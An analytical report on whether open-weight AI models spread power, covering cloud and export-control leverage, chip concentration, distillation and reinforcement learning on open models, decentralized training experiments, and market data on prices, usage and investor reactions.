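A cloud company can close a customer's account. Amazon did this to Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. Parler was offline for about a month before it found another host. In July 2025, the American company Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned Nayara. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

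Neither case involved an open model, but the same thing could happen to someone running one on rented chips. The weights would survive, so recovery would be easier than for a customer of a closed model. Hyperstack went from empty servers to a working Kimi K3 in 52 minutes for about $55. A customer with a copy of the weights stored elsewhere could repeat this the same afternoon if another cloud had 32 free chips and was willing to rent them. An order that bound every large provider would leave far fewer clouds to rent from.

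Cloud companies can also use this power against a government. In September 2025, Microsoft stopped providing some storage and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. People who fear state surveillance may think it was good that the unit depended partly on Microsoft's hardware.

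Export controls limit how many chips a country can buy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The short-lived AI export regulation of January 2025 would have extended limits to most countries, allowing each about 50,000 H100s over three years, with some exemptions. That many chips could make up more than 1,500 clusters like Hyperstack's, enough for many hospitals and ministries, but they amount to less than 3% of the compute OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. Such a limit would do more to stop a country from training models than from running them.

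Smuggling weakens export controls on chips. Epoch cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024. Epoch doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the holdings of the largest American owners.

Governments can also seize machines from their owners. In June 2021, during a temporary ban on cryptocurrency mining, Iranian police took 7,000 mining computers from an abandoned factory in Tehran. AI servers are about as hard to hide as mining computers. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a 32-chip cluster would need around 45 kilowatts, or about as much as 35 average American homes by Epoch's figures for household use. A dissident group could hide a copy of Kimi K3 on a hard disk far more easily than the equipment to run it, though two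 desktop computers would be about as easy to hide as the disk.

### Chips and the next model

Unequal ownership of chips matters most in training. In the statement Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei argued that China could not build stronger models than the United States without American chips, because it can make only a limited number of its own. He based this on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more training compute and data. He accepted that distillation gets around part of the limit, since it takes much less compute than training from scratch. He wrote that it could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but could not help them match or pass it.

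If he is right, chips determine who can lead and distillation determines how closely others can follow. Both matter for renewal, because an open developer with few chips would depend on closed competitors to produce models worth imitating, and those competitors want governments to stop it from imitating them.

Epoch's estimates fit the first half of Amodei's argument. China's share of the chips sold comes to roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, a little less than Anthropic alone was using. No Chinese model led the frontier in 2026. Moonshot's forecast that its major releases would come half as often without foreign computing also supports Amodei, even though Moonshot has no wish to help his case.

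Kimi K3 is evidence against the stronger claim that a developer without a huge stock of chips cannot come close to the frontier. When Moonshot introduced it, it was only a few months behind the best closed models. Distillation may explain some of this, but so may better methods. Moonshot says that changes in design and training make Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning compute into ability. Chinese developers also had more compute than Epoch's 5% figure, which leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. The published evidence does not show how much each factor contributed, and Anthropic would gain commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors.

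A developer also needs far more compute than the final training run takes. Epoch notes that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not to training the models it released. A developer of the next open model also needs compute for failed attempts, or has to learn from others which attempts failed.

### Whether open AI is really open

In a 2024 Nature paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue that open AI does little to spread power, though it can offer transparency, reuse and the chance to build on existing models. Their reason is that an AI system also needs data, human labour, programming tools and compute, and a few large companies have most of these. Publishing a model therefore leaves those companies' position largely intact.

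Open release may even strengthen the companies behind it. The three authors argue that companies that release free tools and models can draw outside developers into their own way of working, then profit from what those developers make. They also warn that companies use claims of openness to seek lighter regulation, relying on the reputation of open-source software even though open AI works differently. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) summarises the argument about compute as being that even "maximally open" releases fail to democratise research and development, because this work still requires a data centre's worth of hardware.

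The later measurements mostly support this for training. The largest owners' share of the world's chips grew by eight percentage points in less than two years, while open models got better and more common. Open release neither caused nor prevented that growth. Unless people can train strong models by pooling scattered machines, a developer without a large cluster has to rent one or find a sponsor who has one.

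The critique is weaker on running models, since a user without a data centre can, for example, switch to a rival cloud. *Under the Hood* (Dieu and Murthy, 2026) describes how DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud company, offered Kimi K3 on the day Moonshot released it, using both Nvidia and AMD chips. The 75 providers in Sarı's index have no common owner, and a customer who can move the same model from one to another has bargaining power over all of them.

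This option protects against a supplier that overcharges better than it protects against a government. Competition between Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies keeps prices down, but both chipmakers and many of the clouds are American, so a single American export rule can restrict them all. A customer abroad would be safer owning some chips before it needs them. Chips from non-American suppliers would also help, and Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. But a foreign buyer that switched to Huawei would depend on Beijing instead of Washington, so it would be better off only if it could still buy from both countries.

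Running small models on their own machines frees people most completely from dependence on cloud companies. Lee and colleagues studied 134 posts and 2,270 comments written between March 2023 and January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who do this. Members valued reliability, privacy and freedom from a company's restrictions, and many cared more about what they could do with a model than whether it met a formal definition of openness. They also complained that tools were hard to learn and that closed models performed better. The members are self-selected enthusiasts, so the study shows that people can manage without a cloud company, but not that most would want to. Members also still relied on others with far more chips to train better models and release them for free.

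## Experiments in building strong models with little or scattered compute

If the companies with large clusters stopped publishing models, outsiders would have to improve open models themselves. They could train an existing open model further, have it learn from a stronger model's answers, or pool their machines over the internet to train a new one. Teams tried all three methods in 2025 and 2026, sometimes in combination.

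### Training an open model further

Fine-tuning needs good examples for the model to imitate. Reinforcement learning needs only problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and the program scores every attempt, for instance by running the code the model wrote. In the version that the start-up Prime Intellect used for its INTELLECT-3 model, attempt $i$ with score $S_i$ gets the credit

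$$A_i=S_i-\bar S$$

where $\bar S$ is the average score for that problem. Training then makes the choices in attempts with positive credit more likely and those in attempts with negative credit less likely. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, all the credits are zero and the model learns nothing. The problems therefore have to be hard for the model, but not so hard that it never solves one.

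Intel Capital, an investor in Prime Intellect, argues that pre-training concentrated frontier AI in a few laboratories and that reinforcement learning "breaks that open". The best evidence comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes how the company built a coding model from Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters. Cursor first continued the pre-training on mostly code, then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks inside a copy of its own product, with the tools the finished model would have.

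Training raised Composer 2's score from 36.0 to 61.3 on CursorBench, a test that Cursor made from its engineers' own coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. Cursor also measured a rise from 65.1 to 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs. But Moonshot had reported 73.0 for the original model with its own set-up, so the real gain may have been tiny. The largest gain was on CursorBench, the test that most resembled the training. Composer 2 is good evidence that an outsider can bring an open model close to the frontier in one speciality, but much weaker evidence about general ability.

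Training Composer 2 also took a lot of compute. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports Cursor's statement that only about a quarter of the compute behind the model went into the original Kimi model, so Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot. For Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi weights, Cursor's share was 85%, or nearly six times Moonshot's, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). Reinforcement learning may have opened frontier work to companies that have plenty of chips but no model of their own, but it has done much less for people without chips.

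*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how Prime Intellect trained a model with relatively little compute. The company started from the base version of Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, which had been pre-trained but not post-trained. It fine-tuned this model on worked answers, many of them written by the open model DeepSeek R1, and then used reinforcement learning. Both stages, including trial runs, took two months on 512 Nvidia H200 chips. Epoch estimates that Anthropic was using more than 2,000 times as much compute at the time.

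| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air, Z.ai's own version | DeepSeek R1, the teacher | GLM-4.6, Z.ai's next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.0 | 82.0 | 73.4 | 90.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 69.3 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 73.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 74.4 | 73.3 | 77.5 | 78.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 81.9 | 73.9 | 75.3 | 83.1 |

*Percentage scores from Prime Intellect's tests. The R1 version is from May 2025.*

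INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's own version of the same base model on every test. But by then Z.ai had released GLM-4.6, which is more than three times as large and scored higher on all four tests in the table. INTELLECT-3's scores were still rising when Prime Intellect stopped training it, so more chips would probably have helped.

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Training could raise its first-attempt success rate to 65% without enabling it to solve any new problems. If reinforcement learning did nothing more than this, improvements to an old open model would soon run out.

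Cursor checked this by tracking both the average score and the best of several attempts on problems it had kept out of training. Both rose, which suggests that the model became able to solve more problems. But a problem the original model would solve once in a thousand attempts also looks impossible in a small sample, so the result doesn't settle the question.

Cursor later stopped building on open models. Huxiu's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) reports that SpaceX agreed in June to buy the company for $60 billion in stock. Cursor trained its next model, which would have at least 1.5 trillion parameters, from scratch with SpaceXAI on more than 100,000 chips. According to Constantin's *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (2026), they meant it to compete with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Once Cursor could afford its own base model, it no longer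 needed Moonshot's. It also sold Composer as a service inside its editor instead of publishing the weights, so people who held copies of Kimi K2.5 did not get the improvements. Prime Intellect, by contrast, published its model, training software and practice problems.

Both projects started from base models that were only months old. Nobody has tried to keep an open model competitive for several years without a new base model, which is what people holding the released weights would have to do if releases stopped.

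### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model's answers, which takes less compute than learning by trial and error through reinforcement learning. A student that solves a hard problem 1% of the time would have to write about a hundred answers to get one good example, while a teacher that solves it half the time would need about two. Reinforcement learning also gives a long answer a single score, which reveals little about which steps were right, whereas the student can learn from every token of a teacher's answer. The student's developer also doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments that went into making the teacher.

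In its January 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek compared two ways of training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. A copy trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, while a copy trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1 scored 73%. Niklas Muennighoff of Stanford and colleagues fine-tuned a similar Qwen model on only 1,000 problems with answers from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and raised the model's AIME score from 27% to 50%. A thousand examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have had most of the knowledge, and the examples taught it to reason at length before answering.

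A model that learns from another can also surpass it on tasks where a computer can check the answers. INTELLECT-3 learned from R1, which has more than six times as many parameters, and then beat it by nearly 15 points on AIME 2025 and by about 7 on programming, though it remained behind on science questions. Prime Intellect added reinforcement learning after the distillation and published no separate score for each step in this comparison, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

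Anthropic says that Chinese developers have done this with its Claude models on a large scale and without permission. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Fortune, 2026). In June it told two US senators in a letter that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That is about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than an ordinary busy customer might make, which would help explain how the activity could continue for six weeks.

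Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article's rebuttal comes from an outside expert, Tian Feng, who formerly led a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He said that developers everywhere use distillation and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". A commentary from Fudan University likewise interprets a US government memo on distillation as an attempt to keep access to frontier AI aligned with American interests.

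These replies concern whether distillation is legitimate, not how much it helped. If Anthropic identified the accounts correctly, there were enough exchanges to matter: 36 times the number of examples that DeepSeek used on the small Qwen model, and more than four times the roughly six million that Prime Intellect used for fine-tuning. But the number of exchanges doesn't show what Alibaba did with them or how much any Qwen model improved.

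The measured lag of several months fits both Amodei's emphasis on distillation and Moonshot's emphasis on better methods. A developer that trains on a closed model's answers has to wait for that model to become available, and a developer that works independently with fewer chips would also be late. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train the same large model with and without a closed model's answers, and no developer has published such a comparison for a model near the frontier.

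The owner of a closed model can stop others from distilling it by closing accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or keeping its best model private. Governments can stop it too. The order that shut down Fable 5 cut off honest customers and copiers alike. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* notes that Anthropic had sent its letter two days earlier. American law offers Anthropic less help against distillation itself. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls don't cover it.

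Nobody can withdraw an open teacher such as R1. An open teacher can also be better in one respect, because anyone with the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, whereas a closed service usually returns only the text. But the best open teacher is months behind the frontier, and some of its ability may come from closed models. No one has tested how far open models could keep improving by teaching one another, with no closed model to learn from.

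### Training across scattered machines

In ordinary training, many chips each process part of a batch of text, then average their proposed changes to the weights before starting the next batch. Fast cables make this practical inside a data centre. Home internet connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second, are far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, over such connections, averaging the changes once for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

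DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, lets machines work alone for much longer. Each of $R$ participants starts with the same weights $\theta$ and trains on its own share of the data for perhaps 100 steps, which gives it the weights $\theta_r$. The participants then exchange the total changes and average them. In the simplest version, the new shared weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\theta-\theta_r)$$

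The DiLoCo paper found that participants could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts communication 500-fold. The loss grows with the number of participants because their copies of the model drift apart. Going from one participant to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this pattern to 10,000 participants and estimates that they would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

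The largest completed run uses a relative of DiLoCo that also compresses what the participants send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, had them exchange updates after every 30 steps, or about every 20 minutes. From each block of 4,096 numbers, a participant sent only the 64 that mattered most, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position:

$$\frac{64\times(2+12)}{4096}\approx0.22\text{ bits per parameter},\qquad \frac{32}{0.22}\approx146$$

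Each update was therefore about 146 times smaller than a full one at 32 bits per parameter, or around 2 gigabytes instead of 290. Participants saved what they had left out and added most of it to their next update, so little information was lost for good. Their chips spent about 94.5% of the time calculating.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the training run without approval, so the organisers needed a defence against cheating. A validator program tested whether a participant's update improved the model on a small sample of text. It also checked that the update helped more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text, which exposed people who copied someone else's work. At least 70 participants contributed during the run, about 17 at a time.

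| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training text (trillion tokens) | Calculations in training | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 | 1.0 | $6\times10^{22}$ | 32.7 |
| Consilience, first run (2025) | 40 | 1.2 | $2.9\times10^{23}$ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 | 1.1 | $4.8\times10^{23}$ | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B (2023), data centre | 70 | 2.0 | $8.4\times10^{23}$ | 65.6 |

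*MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25. Calculations are estimated as six per parameter per token.*

Covenant-72B is a large advance on earlier models trained over the internet, which did little better than guessing on this test. It roughly matched the Llama 2 model that Meta had released almost three years earlier, although it did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues had better methods and data than Meta did in 2023. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute used for xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B did not change that gap much, and it used about 1/200 of the training compute at which China's draft export rules would start to apply.

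Using scattered compute was not cheap, either. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together rent for about $50 an hour, according to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*. If every round took the average time, the run lasted about 80 days and renting the chips would have cost about $1.6 million. Prime Intellect's two months on 512 H200s would cost between $1 million and $2 million at 2026 prices. Yet INTELLECT-3 scored 81.9 on MMLU-Pro, while the chat version of Covenant-72B scored 40.9. The teams ran the test differently, and only INTELLECT-3 reasons before it answers, but those differences alone can't explain so large a gap. For about the same money, starting from someone else's released weights produced a much stronger model than training from scratch on pooled machines.

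Other projects have tried to admit people with ordinary hardware. Cruz, whose company Macrocosmos competes with Covenant's developers, objects that almost nobody can join a run that requires eight B200s. Macrocosmos splits the model so that each machine holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. Its Orion-100B run used 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres to train a model with 100 billion parameters, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. A participant could join for as little as $1.25 an hour, but the company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. At that speed, processing as much text as Covenant-72B did would have taken almost four years. Pluralis has come closest to a true volunteer effort, using more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips for a model with 7.5 billion parameters.

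Epoch AI found that the compute used in training runs spread across scattered machines has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against about fivefold for frontier models. At those rates scattered runs would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that the growth can last that long. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have supplied about $2\times10^{25}$ calculations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4 but well short of the current frontier. The hardware behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, enough to pay for a frontier run, but Bitcoin miners are paid, unlike Folding@home's volunteers. Epoch thinks scattered training could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, and doesn't expect it to reach the frontier this decade.

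Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pre-training, because most of the work is generating attempts at tasks. Each machine can download the current model, generate attempts and send back the text without communicating with the others. In Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*, home computers do this while a single data-centre chip updates the model. Cursor did something similar on a much larger scale for Composer 2, sending weight changes of a few gigabytes to clusters in the United States and Europe that generated the attempts.

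So far, though, scattered machines have not produced a large gain this way. Prime Intellect used more than 800 of them to train INTELLECT-2 from the open model QwQ-32B, which scored about the same as INTELLECT-2, according to defi-kai. The company trained INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster instead. Its blog listed no newer INTELLECT model by June 2026, when the company joined an Nvidia-led coalition to develop open models.

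The largest companies can use these methods too, and those with the most spare chips benefit most. Google DeepMind (2026) has developed a version of DiLoCo that combines different generations of its own chips and uses idle ones wherever they are. In one of Google's tests, it ran more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation.

Scattered training could still matter to people who fear political control, even if it always trails the frontier. Epoch AI notes that many proposals for regulating AI assume that governments can watch a few large data centres. Covenant-72B suggests that people could train a model of roughly 2023 quality without a large data centre. But its participants exchanged all their updates through storage run by Cloudflare, an American company that a government could order to stop, and nobody has tested whether such a run could continue under that kind of pressure.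 Macrocosmos faced hostile conditions on a small scale in June 2025, when it opened an early version of its system to the public. The system collapsed almost at once, partly from overload and partly because some participants attacked it.

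## Market data on prices, use and profits

Most people who use open models pay a company to run them, and they can usually choose between open and closed models. Their purchases can help show whether open models already hold down the prices and profits of closed ones. Much of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards software developers' requests to hundreds of models and adds a fee of about 5%.

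### Use and revenue

Open models do roughly a third of the world's AI work but earn only 4% of the revenue, according to Mozilla, which campaigns for open source. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites the same Mozilla report but puts the share of use at 20%. The 4% probably comes from a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found that open models processed 20.67% of the marketplace's tokens and brought in 4.18% of its revenue. A token from an open model therefore earned about a sixth as much as one from a closed model:

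$$\frac{4.18/20.67}{95.82/79.33}\approx0.17$$

This agrees with the prices Nagle and Yue recorded for open models, which averaged 16% of closed models' prices. Combining the 4% with a usage share of a third would put open models' prices at a twelfth of closed models', about half what they were.

Open models' share of use also changes too fast for one figure to stay accurate. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that open models rose from 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as programmers began using xAI's closed Grok Code Fast 1. Nagle and Yue found no more than about 30% that summer, so the height of the peak is uncertain. In June 2026, Tunguz counted 69%. Mozilla reported that by August, eight of the ten models with the most tokens were open, and seven of those were Chinese.

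The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in late 2025 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of US companies' use of AI models through APIs, the interfaces that let one program send requests to another. That left at most about 12% for other developers' open models. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) names the same three as the major suppliers to companies in April 2026.

| Open models' share | Market and date | Source | Possible interest |
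|---|---|---|---|
| 21% of tokens, 4% of revenue | OpenRouter, May–September 2025 | Nagle and Yue | Nagle also works at the Linux Foundation, which supports open software |
| 25% of tokens | OpenRouter, December 2025 | Demirer and colleagues | Three of the four authors work at Microsoft or Amazon |
| 69% of tokens | OpenRouter, June 2026 | Tunguz | Technology investor |
| At most about 12% of API use | US companies, late 2025 | Menlo Ventures | Investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter |

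These figures can all be roughly right. OpenRouter handles only 1% or 2% of the world's AI use, and Nagle told MIT Sloan that it attracts people more willing than most to try open models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that OpenRouter's data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts. The customers who use open models most therefore tend to be those who can most easily leave a closed supplier anyway. A hospital that has spent a year connecting a closed model to its records is more like the companies in Menlo's estimate than like OpenRouter's users.

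Open-model developers don't receive all of the 4% either, because independent hosts keep what they earn unless a licence requires them to pay the developer a share. Little of the money therefore goes towards training the next model.

### Downloads and local use

Sales data miss people who download a model and run it themselves. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face. Its rankings count only downloads in a model's first year, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.

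Google, Meta and OpenAI accounted for 40% to 60% of model downloads before late 2022. Their share then fell sharply as hobbyists and online groups published thousands of variants of image generators. For models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American developers had 15.8%. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together had 14%. Downloads were also becoming more concentrated again.

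These shares understate how much the public relies on a few developers. Three online groups that mainly repackage other people's models, for instance by compressing them to run on smaller machines, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. The ranking appears to credit a compressed Qwen model to the group that compressed it instead of to Alibaba. Such groups spread copies widely, which helps make releases permanent, but they depend on others to train the models.

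Downloads are also a poor measure of competition with frontier models. One downloaded file may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Models downloaded in 2025 averaged 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had only 406 million, small enough to run on a phone.

Some of the value of running models locally does not appear in revenue. Lee and colleagues found that some r/LocalLLaMA members ran models at home partly because online services kept changing. A single researcher interpreted all the comments, so the findings are somewhat subjective, but this complaint is easy to understand. A downloaded model stays the same, which benefits someone who wants consistent behavior whether or not open release also spreads profits or control over development.

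### Prices of comparable models

Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models using a score that combines several benchmarks. Open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score, based on a difference of about 2 in the natural logarithm of price ($e^{-2}\approx0.135$).

Competition between hosts explains much of the discount. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 at competing prices. Five channels, including Amazon's and Google's clouds, sold Claude Sonnet 4, but all charged the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. Having several hosts therefore does little to lower the price of a closed model.

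The discount is much smaller near the frontier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running the whole Artificial Analysis set of tests on each model.

| Model | Type | Price per million tokens, read / written | Cost of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 |
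| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $2 / $6 | $640 |

*Prices at the time of Kimi K3's release in July 2026.*

Kimi K3 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 and cost 35% less to test. Its price per token was 40% lower, but it produced about twice as many tokens as the median model. It was also the slowest of the six models in the table. The cheapest, Grok 4.5, is closed. It scored somewhat lower than Kimi K3, but its price shows that closed developers can also undercut one another.

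A low posted price may come with poor quality. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models at competing hosts. More expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price did not reliably predict answer quality. One host's copy of a model did almost normally on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. Competition keeps quality up only if customers can tell good hosts from bad ones.

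Many customers pay for closed models even when an open one is cheaper and scores higher. Nagle and Yue estimate that companies worldwide could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching in such cases. They extrapolate from OpenRouter's data to the whole market and assume that only price and benchmark scores matter. Customers may have other good reasons to stay, such as the cost of switching or distrust of Chinese models. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, found that closed models keep their pricing power in work where mistakes are costly. Suppliers of closed models have little reason to lower prices for customers who won't switch.

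### Whether open releases lowered closed prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) collected 62 model prices from 2020 to 2026. The price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-range models every 1.6 years, while the most expensive models showed no clear trend. A statistical test placed the largest change in trend at May 2024, after which prices fell faster, and Du attributes the faster fall to competition.

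DeepSeek released its open V2 model that month at $0.14 per million tokens read. A week later, OpenAI launched the closed GPT-4o at $5, a sixth of GPT-4's launch price. OpenAI could not have developed GPT-4o in a week, but it might have changed the price in response. The test can identify when prices began to fall faster, but not which company caused the change.

Events in China fit the theory better. Later in May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97% and Baidu made two of its models free. But ByteDance had already launched a very cheap closed model, shortly after DeepSeek's release.

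Closed developers seldom cut the price of a model they already sell. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weeks, compared with 10.5% for open ones, and that new closed versions often launched at the old version's price. In November 2025, however, Anthropic priced Opus 4.5 at a third of what the previous Opus had cost. Moonshot had released the open Kimi K2 Thinking 18 days before Opus 4.5, and Google had released the closed Gemini 3 Pro six days before it. The dates alone are not enough to tell whether Anthropic lowered the price because of Moonshot, because of Google, or because it had found a cheaper way to run its models.

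Stable prices don't rule out an effect from open models, either. In the earlier pricing example, the most a closed supplier can charge depends on how much better its model is than the open one. If both improve equally, the price can stay the same while the customer gets a better model. A developer that expects an open rival within months may also set a low price from the start, so the data show no later cut. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open models cap closed models' prices even if nobody switches, and cites industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored the Chinese market since early 2025. But this claim depends on what closed suppliers would have charged without open models, which nobody can observe.

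A stronger test would compare closed models that suddenly face a good open rival with similar closed models that don't. Cheaper chips and better software would lower prices in both groups, so a larger fall in the first group would be evidence that open models restrain closed models' prices. None of these studies includes such a comparison, which is hard to make because closed developers also respond to one another and usually charge one price for every kind of task.

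Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models disappeared, their users would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year. The amount is modest because cheap closed models could do much of the same work. The calculation holds closed prices fixed, so it leaves out any effect open models have in keeping those prices down. In the $35.1 billion market the study estimates, a 10% rise in closed prices would cost customers about $3.4 billion. The benefit from keeping closed prices down could therefore be several times the direct saving, or close to zero.

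### What investors expected

Investors who thought an open release would reduce AI companies' future profits would sell their shares, so asset prices might register a restraint before customers' bills do. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 23 open and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and August 2025. He looked mainly at the yields of US government bonds, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after it. The regression is

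$$\Delta y_t=\sum_{i\in\text{open}}\sum_{s=-15}^{15}\alpha_s\mathbf 1_{t=t_i+s}+\sum_{j\in\text{closed}}\sum_{s=-15}^{15}\beta_s\mathbf 1_{t=t_j+s}+\mu+\varepsilon_t$$

Here $\Delta y_t$ is the change in yield on day $t$, and $\alpha_s$ and $\beta_s$ are the average changes $s$ days from an open and a closed release, respectively. The constant $\mu$ is the general trend and $\varepsilon_t$ is everything else. The sum of the 31 values of $\alpha_s$ is the total movement around an open release.

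Yields on 30-year bonds fell by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around releases of closed AI models and rose by 0.11 to 0.15 around releases of open ones. The difference is statistically strong, but in some checks the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the trend. Björkegren found no similar difference by a model's test score, its distance from the frontier or, among open models, whether it was Chinese.

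The 47 windows cover only about 700 trading days, so an average day falls into two of them. The method has to separate the effects of overlapping windows by assuming that those effects add up. It also assumes that release dates are unrelated to other news that moves bonds.

These movements would not measure market power even if releases caused them. Long-term yields can rise because investors expect faster growth, a greater risk of catastrophe or more borrowing, for example by companies building their own AI systems. Share prices would be more direct evidence, but those results are too imprecise to support a conclusion. In 2023 and 2024, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta all did worse around open releases than around closed ones. In the full sample, shares in Google and Amazon did slightly better around open releases. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, advises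 a Microsoft institute on the economics of AI.

Taboga, who works at the Bank of Italy, compared share prices around two large open releases.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| MiniMax | Not available | −17.1% |
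| Z.ai | Not available | −35.1% |

DeepSeek reported very low training costs, which led investors to expect less demand for chips. Kimi K3 came with no news of low training costs and was priced like a frontier model, and two Chinese developers that also publish open models lost the most. Contracts tied to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic lost only 5.0% and 1.8%, respectively. An open release may thus hurt other open developers more than the closed leaders, which is a problem for renewal. Taboga does not claim that the releases caused all of this, since both windows fell during earnings season and the second also overlapped with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

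*AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) found that companies whose shares moved with growth in AI use later earned higher returns, but only when the measure was closed-model or paying use, not open-weight use. This is consistent with the low revenue from open models, but it doesn't show whether open models reduced the profits of closed ones.

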